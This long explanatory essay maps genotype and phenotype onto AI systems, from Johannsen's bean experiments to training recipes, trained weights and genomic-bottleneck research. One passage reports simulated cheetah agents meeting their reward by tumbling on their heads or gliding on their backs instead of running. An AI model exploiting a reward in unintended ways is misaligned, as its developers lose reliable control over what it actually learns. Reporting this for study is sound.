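# Which parts of an AI system play the role of genotype and phenotype

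## What are a genotype and a phenotype, and what would count as one in an AI system?

An organism's genotype is the material it inherits, which parents copy to their offspring and the offspring's cells use to build the body. Its phenotype is its observable traits, including its behaviour. A genotype does not fix a phenotype by itself, and even identical twins have different fingerprints. Plants that look the same can also have different genotypes, and so produce quite different offspring.

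People who ask whether one can predict an AI system's behaviour from its design have borrowed this distinction, but they disagree about how to apply it. An AI model begins as a plan and some training code, and ends as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Some writers treat the plan and code as the genotype, while others treat the trained weights as the genotype. This choice largely determines what training, data and instructions correspond to in the analogy, and what it would mean to predict behaviour "from the genotype".

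### Johannsen's beans

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the words "genotype" and "phenotype" in a 1909 textbook (Dietrich and DiMarco 2026, *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*). The words came out of a puzzle about breeding. The English statistician Francis Galton had found that parents who were 3 inches from the average height had grown children who were, on average, 2 inches from it in the same direction. Galton's followers concluded that ordinary small differences between individuals are partly heritable, so a breeder who kept choosing individuals at one extreme would gradually shift the whole race toward it.

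Johannsen suspected that these averages hid a mixture of types. In *Om Darwinismen, set fra Arvelighedslærens Standpunkt* ("About Darwinism, seen from the point of view of the science of heredity"), Johannsen (1903) argued that a population can be a mixture of several inherited types, and that statistics on an unsorted mixture give only rules of thumb about that mixture. The common bean fertilises itself, so Johannsen could use it to separate the types. All the descendants of one self-fertilised plant form what Johannsen called a pure line. Each member of the line has only one ancestor in each generation, so the members should be nearly uniform in what they inherit. Johannsen weighed the seeds of many lines, sowed light ones and heavy ones, and weighed the seeds of the next crop.

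Across all the beans, heavier mother beans had heavier offspring, as Galton's followers expected. Botany online's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations* reproduces Johannsen's figures for roughly 5,500 offspring of a brown variety. Mother beans of about 200 milligrams had offspring averaging 438 milligrams, and mother beans of about 700 milligrams had offspring averaging 560. The difference between the offspring averages was 122 milligrams, about a quarter of the difference between the mothers. Within a single line, heavier mother beans did not have heavier offspring. In the figures for one line in The Agricos' study guide *What is Pure Line theory?*, the mother beans range from 250 to 600 milligrams, while the averages of their offspring vary between 434 and 498 with no trend, around an average of 454 for the whole line.

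By Johannsen's account, the seeds within one line varied almost as much as those in the whole population, so there was variation to select from. But this variation came from things like a pod's position on the plant and the nourishment that reached it, as Botany online explains, and none of it passed to the next generation.

Selection seemed to work in the mixture because it changed the proportions of the lines. Suppose a variety contains lines with typically narrow, medium and broad seeds, and their ranges overlap. A breeder who picks out narrow seeds gets many from the narrow lines, a good number of undersized seeds from the medium lines, and a few extremely undersized ones from the broad lines. The next crop is somewhat narrower on average because the narrow lines now have a larger share, but the lines themselves have not changed. Further selection continues this sorting until a single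 type remains, after which it has no effect. Roll-Hansen (2009), in *Sources of Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype Theory*, takes the core of the experiment to be that Galton's partial regression was an effect of selection between stable types.

In the experiment, Johannsen could predict a plant's seeds better from the line it belonged to than from its mother's characteristics, as Peirson notes in *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction*. That result fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "inheritance". Johannsen's *The genotype conception of heredity* (1911, reprinted 2014) opens by pointing out that biology took the word from the handing on of money, things, rights and duties. Parent and offspring beans resemble each other to the extent that both grew from the same inherited material, not because a heavy parent hands on its heaviness.

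It follows that organisms with identical genotypes can have different phenotypes, and that organisms with identical phenotypes can have different genotypes (The Finch and Pea, *One of world's best ideas*, 2014). The second point matters as much as the first to anyone who works backwards from behaviour. For example, every normal fruit fly has three simple light receptors on top of its head, but Dietrich and DiMarco write that this uniformity masks genetic differences between the flies. When experimenters disturbed the flies' development, some had two receptors or fewer, and by breeding from those the experimenters eventually obtained a line that had two without any disturbance.

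Historians still argue about what Johannsen meant. Dietrich and DiMarco read his 1909 phenotype as a statistical concept, the centre around which a set of measurements clusters. Roll-Hansen holds that this misreads the early texts and that both concepts applied to individual organisms from the start. Biologists have since added more meanings. One survey that Dietrich and DiMarco cite found seven meanings of "genotype" and five of "phenotype" in textbooks and dictionaries. The AI debate has therefore borrowed two terms whose meanings are unsettled. The historical dispute also carries over to language models. A language model usually draws its words at random from a set of probabilities, so its "phenotype" could mean one answer or the whole spread of answers.

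### Development, reaction norms and the Weismann barrier

Development is the process by which a genotype, in an environment, produces a phenotype. Because environments differ, a single genotype corresponds to many possible phenotypes, and biologists describe the whole set with a function called the reaction norm, which gives the phenotype that one genotype produces in each environment. In symbols,

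P = f_G(E),

where P is the phenotype, E the environment, and f_G the reaction norm of genotype G. The German zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the idea in 1909 after growing genetically identical water fleas in lakes with different amounts of algae to eat, and measuring how their shapes changed with the food supply. Johannsen at first equated the genotype with the reaction norm. Later, when more was known about the material basis of heredity, he moved the two apart.

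Knowing P in one environment may be little help in predicting it in another. Dietrich and DiMarco describe a 1948 experiment in which Clausen, Keck and Hiesey cut young wild *Achillea* plants into three pieces each and grew the pieces at low, medium and high elevations in the Sierra Nevada. One genotype grew tallest at the low site, shortest at the middle one and second tallest at the high one. Across all the plants, height at one site did not correlate with height at the others. Even f_G(E) is a simplification, because chance also affects the phenotype. A fly may have six bristles on its right side and eight on its left, although both sides share the same genes and, in any usual sense, the same surroundings.

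Natural selection changes the mix of genotypes in a population over many generations, whereas development takes place within one life and leaves the genotype unchanged. Selection requires that members of the population vary, that their variations are at least partly heritable, and that some members leave more descendants than others because of those variations. The heritable variations that help survival and reproduction then become more common.

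Genotype and phenotype stay distinct because the genotype shapes the phenotype but is not shaped by it. August Weismann, a German biologist, argued in 1892 that an animal's germ cells, the line of cells that gives rise to eggs and sperm, produce the rest of the body but receive nothing back from it. Learning, training or injury changes an animal's body, and those changes die with it. This one-way relationship is called the Weismann barrier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, also called *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, gives Weismann's reason: the germ material separates early from the other tissues and lies beyond the environment's reach, so offspring cannot inherit acquired characteristics. Johannsen used racehorses as an example. Exercise develops the individual horse but does not change its foals, and a breed improves because breeders choose the horses that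 did best in training.

The barrier does not hold in plants, where ordinary tissue can give rise to reproductive cells. Johannsen thought Weismann had gone much too far, and cited yeast that permanently lost the ability to form spores after several generations in high heat. More recently, biologists have found chemical marks on DNA that cells inherit from other cells and that offspring sometimes inherit from their parents. Dietrich and DiMarco point out that a broad enough definition of the genotype would include these marks.

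### How a language model comes to exist

We need to know the parts of an AI system before we can ask which one resembles a genotype. The steps below are for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and most AI agents.

Engineers first choose an architecture, the plan that specifies a neural network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. The architecture determines where the weights go but not their values. A program then sets the weights to random numbers. The network can run with these random weights, but it produces gibberish.

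Pre-training comes next, and it uses most of the text. The training code feeds the network a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the code measures how badly it did. With θ standing for all the weights together and x₁, x₂, … for the successive fragments, the usual measure of error is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

the average over T fragments of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the fragment that really came next. The code then works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower L, and moves all of them a small step that way:

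θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η is the size of the step. This procedure is gradient descent. After a huge number of such steps the network can continue almost any text plausibly. L is an example of a training objective, a quantity that training pushes up or down.

Developers then change the model's behaviour by training it further. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of data, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods start with the weights from earlier training.

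The weights usually stay fixed once a model is deployed. The developer copies them to many machines, and each copy receives a context, which is all the input the model has when it runs, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of any tools it has used. The context can change the model's behaviour considerably. For example, a model given three invented words and their meanings can use them correctly in its next sentence, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

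A model's recipe is the architecture, training code, objective and settings that developers use to train it. Writers differ over whether the recipe also includes the training data. When a company builds its next model, it commonly edits the old recipe, keeping most of it, and starts training from new random weights. When somebody fine-tunes an existing model, training starts from the old weights instead. AI therefore has two lines of descent, one of recipes and one of weights, and most of the disagreement about the genotype comes from writers focusing on one or the other.

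### Four tests for a candidate genotype

The biology gives four things to ask of anything that somebody proposes as a genotype:

1. Do descendants receive a copy of it?
2. If a copy differs from the original, do later descendants inherit the difference?
3. Does the process that builds the phenotype use it?
4. Does it stay the same while the phenotype varies?

In the bean field, the soil passes the third test because a plant grows out of it, but fails the first because a seed contains no copy of the soil. The weight of an individual bean fails the second, since Johannsen found that a bean can be unusually heavy without changing its line. The fourth test is what makes the distinction useful. If the inherited material changed with every change in the plant, no one could hold it constant and ask how much the surroundings contribute.

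The tests quickly rule out some parts of an AI system. A context passes the third test, because the model uses it to produce an answer. But in ordinary use nobody copies it into a successor model, and the answers usually vary because the context does, so it looks much more like surroundings than inheritance. The recipe and the trained weights are harder cases, because each passes enough of the tests to have serious defenders.

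The first and third tests belong together for a reason that the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed in 1966 after von Neumann's death, presents his account. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies; a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the other two in order. The machine also carries a description of all three parts. When the machine reproduces, the constructor follows this description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine.

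The constructor therefore interprets the description as instructions, while the copier treats it as a string of symbols. Without the copier, the offspring would work but couldn't reproduce, because it would have no description to build from. Including a description of the description wouldn't remove the need for a copier, since that inner description would need another inside it, and so on without end. Von Neumann's scheme also explains the second test. An error in the description persists because it appears in both the offspring's body and the offspring's own description, whereas damage to the parent's body alone appears in neither.

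A cell interprets its DNA when it makes proteins, and copies it letter by letter, whatever the sequence means, when it divides. Computer files can also be used in both ways. A developer can run a training script or a file of weights, or copy either one to a new project. Von Neumann's point therefore rules out things that people only use or only copy, but both the recipe and the weights remain candidates. In both cases, people and their computers, rather than the system the file produces, normally do the copying and building that von Neumann's automaton did for itself.

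### One cause among several

One objection to looking for the genotype at all comes from developmental systems theory, a position in the philosophy of biology associated with Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray. It holds that genes are one of several causes of an organism, and that there is no reason to single them out as the cause that contains its design. Dietrich and DiMarco, citing these three, write that the complete DNA sequence does not specify the organism. The outcome also depends on the sequence of environments and on the developmental processes themselves. For example, an embryo kept outside the temperature range in which it can live will not develop into an animal, whatever its DNA.

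The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt gave fruit flies of the normal genotype a heat shock at particular moments in their development, and they grew up indistinguishable by eye from known mutants. He called these flies phenocopies. Oyama argues that both the mutant and the phenocopy got the trait from a genotype and a set of conditions acting together. The mutant's pairing of the two is more typical, but in Oyama's view that doesn't make it more "genetic". Even Johannsen might have had some sympathy with this view. Roll-Hansen (2014) describes him insisting, late in life, that the genes then being mapped on chromosomes could explain only part of heredity.

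The usual reply is that many causes are necessary, but they don't all have the same kind of control. A radio's power switch and tuning dial must both be in the right position before anyone hears a given station, but the switch determines only whether there is sound, while the dial determines which station plays. Philosophers call the dial the more specific cause. This control can be roughly measured in bits. A cause with k possible settings can select among at most k outcomes, which gives it up to log₂ k bits of control. A switch has one bit, and a stretch of DNA n letters long has up to 2n bits, because each position can hold any of four letters. The figure for proteins is lower, because several DNA triplets code for the same amino acid. An enzyme that reads the DNA is just as necessary as the sequence, but for most purposes it acts like the switch.

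This seems right, and it gives biologists a reason to single out DNA when they ask why a cell makes one protein rather than another. But it does not show that DNA is the only specific cause. In animals and plants, other molecules determine which pieces of a gene's transcript the cell keeps, and so which of several proteins it makes. Whether a cause is specific also depends on the outcome in question. In many turtle species, nest temperature has a precise influence on sex, because it determines whether the animal is male or female, but only a crude influence on most of the body.

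Causal specificity is an awkward test for finding the genotype of an AI system. It rules out electricity, which acts only as a switch and which nobody proposes as a genotype. But the training data are an extremely specific cause of what a model does. With the same architecture and code, different texts can produce a model that answers in another language or gives different facts about the same town. Anyone who argues that the genotype is the recipe without the data therefore has to rely on copying and inheritance instead of specificity. The trained weights are also very specific causes, since small changes to them can alter particular answers, but they became so through training on the data, whereas an organism inherits its genes.

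### The two mappings side by side

There are two main ways to assign the roles. In the recipe mapping, the recipe is the genotype, and training is development or lifetime learning. In the weights mapping, the weights are the genotype, training is natural selection, and behaviour in context is the phenotype.

| Role in biology | Recipe mapping | Weights mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | The recipe: architecture, training code, objective and settings (some versions add the data) | The trained weights |
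| Selection | Developers keep, edit or drop recipes from one model to the next | Training adjusts the weights according to the objective |
| Development | Training turns random initial weights into a working model | The model runs, and its weights and context together produce an output |
| Environment | Training data, where they are not part of the recipe; later, the context | The context; during training, the data and the objective act as the selecting environment |
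| Lifetime learning | Training, especially fine-tuning after the main run; also in-context learning | In-context learning |
| Phenotype | The trained model: its weights and its behaviour | Behaviour in context |

Entries from different columns can't be freely combined, because the choice of genotype limits what can fill the other roles. If the weights are the genotype, every training step changes the genotype. Development by definition leaves the genotype unchanged, so training can't be development. It has to be something that alters genotypes over time, and natural selection is the obvious candidate, though how good a candidate is a separate question. Development and lifetime learning then have to happen while the weights stay fixed, which includes everything that happens when the model runs.

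If the genotype is instead the recipe, meaning the code, settings and architecture, then training happens within one individual's life, because the recipe stays the same throughout a training run. The trained weights are acquired during that life, like a grown brain, and the next model trained from scratch does not inherit them. Selection then has to happen between models, when developers compare results and decide which recipe to carry forward.

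How we interpret an event depends on which mapping we use. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot until it stops giving medical advice. On the recipe mapping, the chatbot has learned something and its genotype is unchanged. On the weights mapping, its genotype has changed, and any model built from the new weights will inherit the change. Or suppose two training runs differ only in their random initial weights and produce models that behave differently. On the recipe mapping, the models are something like twins, with one genotype and two phenotypes, and the difference between them is due to developmental chance. On the weights mapping, they have different genotypes, and their random initial weights are more like two different founding ancestors.

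What it means to predict a phenotype depends on whether the genotype is the training recipe or the weights. Predicting from the recipe means forecasting, before training, what sort of model will result, while predicting from the weights means forecasting what an already trained model will do in contexts nobody has tried. Someone could succeed at one and fail at the other.

People who work closely with neural networks do not always use one consistent mapping to biology, and often do not need to. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021), a short essay by a researcher known for studying how networks compute internally, lists a set of comparisons and states at the start of most entries what corresponds to what. These correspondences change from entry to entry. In the first, weights are DNA, and networks that reuse the same weights in many places are compared with animals whose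 bodies repeat the same segment. In a later entry, the model is an organism and its weights are its body, though Olah puts a question mark on the weights. Neurons are genes in an entry on single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, since single genes can have several unrelated effects. Later, the genes are features, the patterns a network has learned to detect, which compete for a place in the network as gene variants compete in a population. An alternative to that last comparison treats features as species and the model as an ecosystem.

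Training's role in the analogy also varies. Most of the evolutionary entries equate learning with evolution. The anatomy entry, elsewhere in the essay, describes training as a way of sampling "alien evolution", then adds that a researcher who watches a network during training is doing developmental anatomy. Olah also reports a comparison made by others. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, needed an enormous amount of text to train but could then learn a new task from a few examples in its context, much as evolution slowly produces animals that learn quickly within a lifetime. This last comparison fits the weights mapping, whereas treating the weights as the body fits the recipe mapping.

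Olah calls the essay a rough note, describes its contents as speculative and non-rigorous, and warns that he might not stand by them after more thought. Each analogy is meant to suggest where a researcher might look next and only has to hold within its own entry, so none of this is a mistake on his part. But a reader who combined "weights are DNA" from one entry with "training is developmental anatomy" from another would end up with an organism whose genome changes at every moment of its growth. Johannsen's question of how much the inherited material settles and how much it leaves open has no answer for such an organism. Anyone who claims that an AI's genotype does or does not determine its behaviour therefore needs to say first which part of the system is the genotype. One person may say that it does not, thinking of a training script, and another that it very largely does, thinking of a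 finished file of weights, and both may be right.

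## Are the architecture and training code the genome?

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, sets out the recipe mapping in a table and calls it "genome = code". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can learn and do the full range of human intellectual work.) His example is a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. The table pairs the human genome with the repository of code used to train and run the player, a person's lifetime of learning with the player's training, and an adult's thinking and behavior with the trained player.

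The repository contains a plan of the network, a rule for adjusting the weights and a way of counting reward, but no Pac-Man strategy, which appears during training. Byrnes thinks the human genome works in much the same way. In his view, it gives a baby a brain that can learn and innate drives that make some outcomes rewarding, and almost everything an adult knows comes later.

The table has no row for evolution because engineers take its place, which Byrnes calls intelligent design. One commenter on the essay proposed a row comparing the evolution of genomes over millions of generations with the evolution of code libraries over thousands of days, as better code succeeds in the market and gains researchers' esteem. The row seems right, since recipes are developed from earlier ones. A recipe also does well on the four tests for a genotype. Developers copy it into the next project, their edits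 persist in later versions, the training run uses it, and it stays the same while the weights change.

### Does it matter who writes the code?

Byrnes proposed the table to replace an analogy in which an automated search, such as gradient descent, corresponds to evolution and the trained model corresponds to the brain. He was arguing against the forecast that a search would do most of the design work for AGI and that people would not understand how the resulting system learned.

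Byrnes pointed out that engineers who borrow from nature rarely imitate evolution. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but didn't run a search over generations of flying machines. Programmers had also written the well-known learning algorithms themselves, and Byrnes thought they had good reason to. Automated search suits algorithms that need little computing power but are too complicated for a person to write, such as an image classifier that has to handle the shapes and colours of every kind of truck. Learning algorithms can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but they work by a few general principles, so a person can write them.

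Running time matters because a search gets information only from finished trials. If each candidate needed months to build an understanding of the world before anyone could score it, the search would get through very few candidates, and the programmers would start debugging by hand. Byrnes also expected a learning algorithm buried in a network's weights to run slowly. If some of the network's matrix multiplications amount to sorting a list, for example, neither the programmer nor the compiler can detect this and substitute ordinary sorting code. Byrnes estimated the slowdown at several orders of magnitude, while one commenter thought it would be well under tenfold for almost any algorithm people care about.

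Another commenter complained that Byrnes had left out a whole field of research on automated search, including a 2021 system that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that the system had searched only for one short formula, which had to be fitted into thousands of lines of human-written code, and that its designers had made sure the known method was among the options. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that such searches stay small because, for a fixed computing budget, developers get more from one large training run than from millions of tiny ones with slightly different architectures.

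This dispute is about the forecast, and its outcome doesn't change the table. A crop has a genotype whether a breeder, a gene editor or natural selection produced it. Likewise, if a search program or another AI model writes the training code, developers still copy that code and training still uses it.

GPT-3's in-context learning was harder to fit into the table, because the ability came from gradient descent rather than from code anyone had written, and its workings were opaque. A commenter argued that part of the learning algorithm is therefore in the weights, so training resembles natural selection after all and the trained network resembles the brain. Byrnes answered that a model with fixed weights could recombine what it knew but couldn't keep building new ideas on top of new ideas, just as a person can't learn linear algebra without changing any synapses. The commenter suggested that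 an external memory might make weight changes unnecessary. Language models with fixed weights have since gone much further on long problems than GPT-3 could, so the commenter's objection is stronger now than it was in 2021.

The recipe mapping can account for some of this, because people also learn how to learn, for instance in a study skills course. But training probably shapes a network more than lifetime learning shapes a person. As another commenter put it, training divides a network into layers for vision and regions for language, whereas nearly everyone's brain shares much of the corresponding layout. Byrnes guessed that this layout takes at most a few thousand bits to specify, and that engineers could supply them. Engineers mostly haven't done so for today's language models. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he still holds that language models are not AGI,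 and expects the most important systems to have explicit reward functions, which programmers will have to design. His table fits systems of that kind better than it fits chatbots.

### How much can a genome or a script specify?

Size gives a rough check on the mapping. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026). At 2 bits per base, the whole sequence comes to

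3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 750 megabytes.

Byrnes estimates that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses. Recording one bit per synapse, such as "strong" or "weak", would take 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the size of the genome. A full wiring list would also have to name the neurons that each synapse joins. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) includes this information and estimates that the human cortex needs at least 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as many as the genome has. The paper calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

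Some animals, such as the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, have a genome large enough to list every connection between their neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one entry for every possible connection has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Its genome can hold up to about 200 million bits.

These figures measure storage, which isn't the same as information. Byrnes added a correction to his essay explaining that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information, because one short rule describes them all. The 750 megabytes are likewise only an upper limit on the genome's information about the brain, since DNA also encodes other parts of the body, such as the liver and skeleton. Even so, he thinks the gap is wide enough to show that people learn nearly all their knowledge after conception.

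The code that defines and trains an AI model is smaller than the weights it produces by a similar factor. Training programs range from kilobytes to megabytes, and weights can take up terabytes. For example, a 1-megabyte program that trains a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, produces a 2-terabyte file, 2 million times the size of the program. The exact ratio means little, because the program relies on software libraries and chips that its file doesn't contain, much as a genome relies on a cell.

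For AI, however, it is possible to say where the extra information comes from. If the computation is exactly repeatable, anyone with the code, the data and the seed (the number from which the program generates its random starting weights) can reproduce the weights. So

K(θ) ≤ |code| + |data| + |seed| + c,

where K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights θ, the bars stand for sizes in bits, and c is a small constant. Before training, the data term is zero. The random weights already fill 2 terabytes, but they contain no more information than a short program and a seed. Nearly everything the file gains after that comes from the data.

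The size limit also affects what kinds of things a genome can specify. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay by Alex Turner, argues that a genome can wire a circuit to cells in the retina, because those cells grow in predictable places, but can't easily wire one to a concept such as death, because each brain learns the concept for itself and stores it in a different place. A programmer has the same difficulty. Before training, no particular weight stands for "polite" or "dangerous", so the code can reward certain outputs but can't specify the concept itself. The argument isn't conclusive, since a genome might locate a concept by using a few crude examples and connecting to whichever neuron responds to them. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe the brain's inborn reward circuitry,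 and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants.

### Growing a network from a small genome

Animals are born with some abilities. Spiders, for example, build webs without being taught, so their genomes must lead to circuits that work from the start. Shuvaev and colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory tested how well a small description could produce such a circuit. They used a small neural network as the genome and had it generate the weights of a much larger one.

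Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecular markers that guide growing nerve fibres. The small network, which the paper calls the g-network, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them:

w_ij = g(b_i, b_j),

where b_i and b_j are the labels and w_ij is the weight. Running it on every pair fills in the whole large network, or p-network ("p" for phenotype). The labels don't need storing, because the researchers assign them by a fixed scheme. They also grow slowly: N neurons need only about log₂ N digits each, so in principle a small g-network can describe a very large p-network.

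The researchers wanted a g-network that was small and whose p-network worked at birth. They wrote the goal as minimising

J = E₀(G) + λH(G),

where E₀(G) is the p-network's error before it has learned anything, H(G) is the amount of information in the genome G, and λ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error. They trained the p-network briefly on its task, trained the g-network to imitate the resulting weights, used the g-network to generate a fresh p-network, and started again. For the image tasks they repeated this cycle 500 times.

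On handwritten digits, a p-network with 636,010 parameters normally starts at 10 percent correct, which is chance, and reaches about 98 percent after training. A g-network with about 2,000 parameters, a 322-fold compression, generated a p-network that scored 94 percent before any training of its own. With 1,038-fold compression, the score was about 80 percent. Colour photographs were harder, with initial scores of 76 percent at 92-fold compression and 56 percent at 361-fold, compared with 89 percent for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, performance before training stayed close to the trained level up to roughly 3,500-fold compression.

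The researchers also hoped that compressing the weights into a small genome would keep what was generally useful and drop the rest. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. But a genome trained on the colour photographs helped with pictures of house numbers as much as copying the full set of trained weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network with the compressed layer reached 50 percent correct in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to hold features that many images share, while the late ones hold features specific to the task.

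On their original task, the networks built from compressed genomes started from a higher score than a network trained from scratch, then followed the same learning curve. The genomes gave them inborn skill at that task but did not make them learn it faster.

The experiments show that a genome far too small to list a network's connections can still produce a network that is good at a task from the start. They are much weaker evidence of how real genomes do this. Shuvaev and colleagues describe their training loop as Lamarckian because what each p-network learned went back into the genome for the next generation, which the Weismann barrier prevents in animals. Their genome also produces exactly the same weights every time, whereas real development involves chance. A later version, described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), encodes a range of likely values for each weight and samples from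 it, and it outperforms the original at high compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi and Khajehabdollahi, 2026) extends the idea to reservoir networks, in which a complex network processes the input and a simple layer produces the output.

The experiments don't support Byrnes's table well, because the g-network is a small set of trained weights that stores the results of earlier learning, not training code. An ordinary recipe for a language model has nothing like it, since the model starts with random weights. According to a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory article on the views of Anthony Zador, who co-wrote the paper, GPT-3 and other AI programs lack a genome and the millions of years of evolution behind it. This conflicts with Byrnes's view less than it seems to, because the two mean different things by "genome". Byrnes means whatever specifies how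 the system learns, which a training script does, while Zador is thinking of inborn wiring that already works, and a training script supplies very little of that.

### Are the training data part of the genotype?

The simplest argument for treating the training data as environment is that developers can change the data without changing anything else. Byrnes notes that the same GPT code can produce a model that predicts English words or one that predicts image pixels, depending on what it trains on. Biologists measure a reaction norm in the same way, by holding the genotype fixed and varying the environment. A child's first language also comes from the people around it, not from its genome.

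The size of the training text also suggests that it isn't part of the genotype. Ten trillion word fragments, at about four characters each, make some 40 terabytes of text, twenty times the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. If the text belonged to the genotype, the genotype would be larger than the network it produces, and there would be no bottleneck to explain.

Data, however, pass all four tests for a genotype. Developers copy a data set exactly from one project to the next. If someone removes a batch of medical pages, every later model trained on that version is trained without them. Training uses the data, which stay the same while the weights change. Developers also have more control over the data than the word "environment" suggests, since they choose, filter and pay for them. A developer who wants the next model to be better at chemistry may well add chemistry papers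 without changing the code, and a history of that developer's models that recorded only the code would omit the change.

Human culture shows that something can be inherited without being genetic. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope treats culture as a way for each generation to give the next better training data for learning within a lifetime. Children inherit books and schools this way, but biologists still count these as part of a child's environment. Training data are likewise an inherited environment, which developers pass on far more precisely than any parent can.

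The boundary between code and data is less clear in reinforcement learning. The Pac-Man player learns from games that it plays itself, so there may be no data file, and the game is a program that developers copy along with the rest of the code. For the objective, Byrnes has in mind a reward function that programmers write, much as evolution gave us a liking for sugar. But developers of chatbots often train a second network on people's ratings of answers and use its scores as the reward, so this part of the recipe comes largely from data.

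For most purposes, it seems better to count the data as environment, mainly because this lets a developer separate the effect of changing the code from the effect of changing the data. But someone who wants to know what a company's next model will inherit from its last has good reason to count both the code and the data as genome.

### What the recipe leaves open

With the data counted separately, the recipe mapping gives

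θ = T(R, D, s) and P = B(θ, c),

where R is the recipe, D the data, s the random seed and c the context. T stands for training and B for running the trained model. R is one of four things that determine the behaviour P. Someone who has only the training script can work out how large the model will be, how much text it can take in at once and what quantity training will push down. The script doesn't settle whether the model will speak Finnish, or whether it will agree to write a phishing email. A human genome is similar in this respect: it makes it very likely that a child will learn to talk, without determining what language the child will speak.

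Neither the genome nor the training code fully determines the result, but the reasons are partly different. Quanta Magazine describes a genome that cells read differently depending on their type and circumstances. The same protein can switch a gene on in one kind of cell and off in another, so the article rejects the picture of the genome as a program. A training script is a program, and it produces the same weights when run with the same data and seed on a computer that does its arithmetic in the same order. The script mostly lacks the other inputs, which a developer has on file. How much the seed alone can change the result is a separate question that requires comparing repeated runs.

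Yet having all the inputs doesn't make the result easy to predict. Shuvaev and colleagues also trained networks to make a simulated cheetah run, rewarding forward speed and penalizing the use of force. Starting from random weights, the networks often learned to tumble forward on the cheetah's head, or to flip over and glide on its back. Both earned about as much reward as ordinary running. Someone who had read the reward function and the rest of the code would have known that the cheetah would probably move forward, but not that it would often do so on its head or back.

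The cheetahs that started from a compressed genome all ran conventionally, under the same reward. When the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, these cheetahs did badly at first but recovered within a few hundred attempts, much sooner than networks that started from the full trained weights. The networks had only about 6,000 parameters, so the result may not apply to large models. Still, the objective alone didn't determine the strategy, and the starting weights had a large effect on it.

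Developers therefore tend to test a recipe by training small models first, then adjusting the settings based on the results before paying for the large run. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-4. Plant breeders do much the same with trial plots, where the results depend on the soil as well as the seed.

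## Are the trained weights the genome?

Many developers never do a full training run. They download the finished weights of someone else's model, fine-tune them on their own data and publish the result, which another developer may then fine-tune again. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts millions of them, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM DNA* that the family relations among models often go unrecorded. In such a lineage, the weights file passes from one model to the next, even if the company that made the first model never released its training code.

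### The case for the weights

Every conversation with a chatbot uses an exact copy of the same weights, much as nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome. Fine-tuned models inherit the weights too, along with any changes that earlier developers made to them.

The same weights can produce a sonnet in one conversation and a corrected spreadsheet formula in another. In the earlier notation, P = B(θ, c), anyone who has the weights can hold θ constant while changing the context c. This gives an unusually clean reaction norm, whereas a biologist who wants to test one genotype in several environments has to find twins, take cuttings or breed a pure line.

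Trained weights also outlast the training run. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes how the animals of one generation go through many billions of learning steps and then die, and everything they learned is lost. On the recipe mapping, the trained weights correspond to a grown brain. A developer can copy these weights with a single command, but no animal can give its offspring a copy of its brain.

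The weights also resemble a genome in that nobody wrote them. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a reason. Nobody can explain a language model's weights or human DNA this completely. In both cases an automatic process made a great many small changes, and no designer recorded what each part was for.

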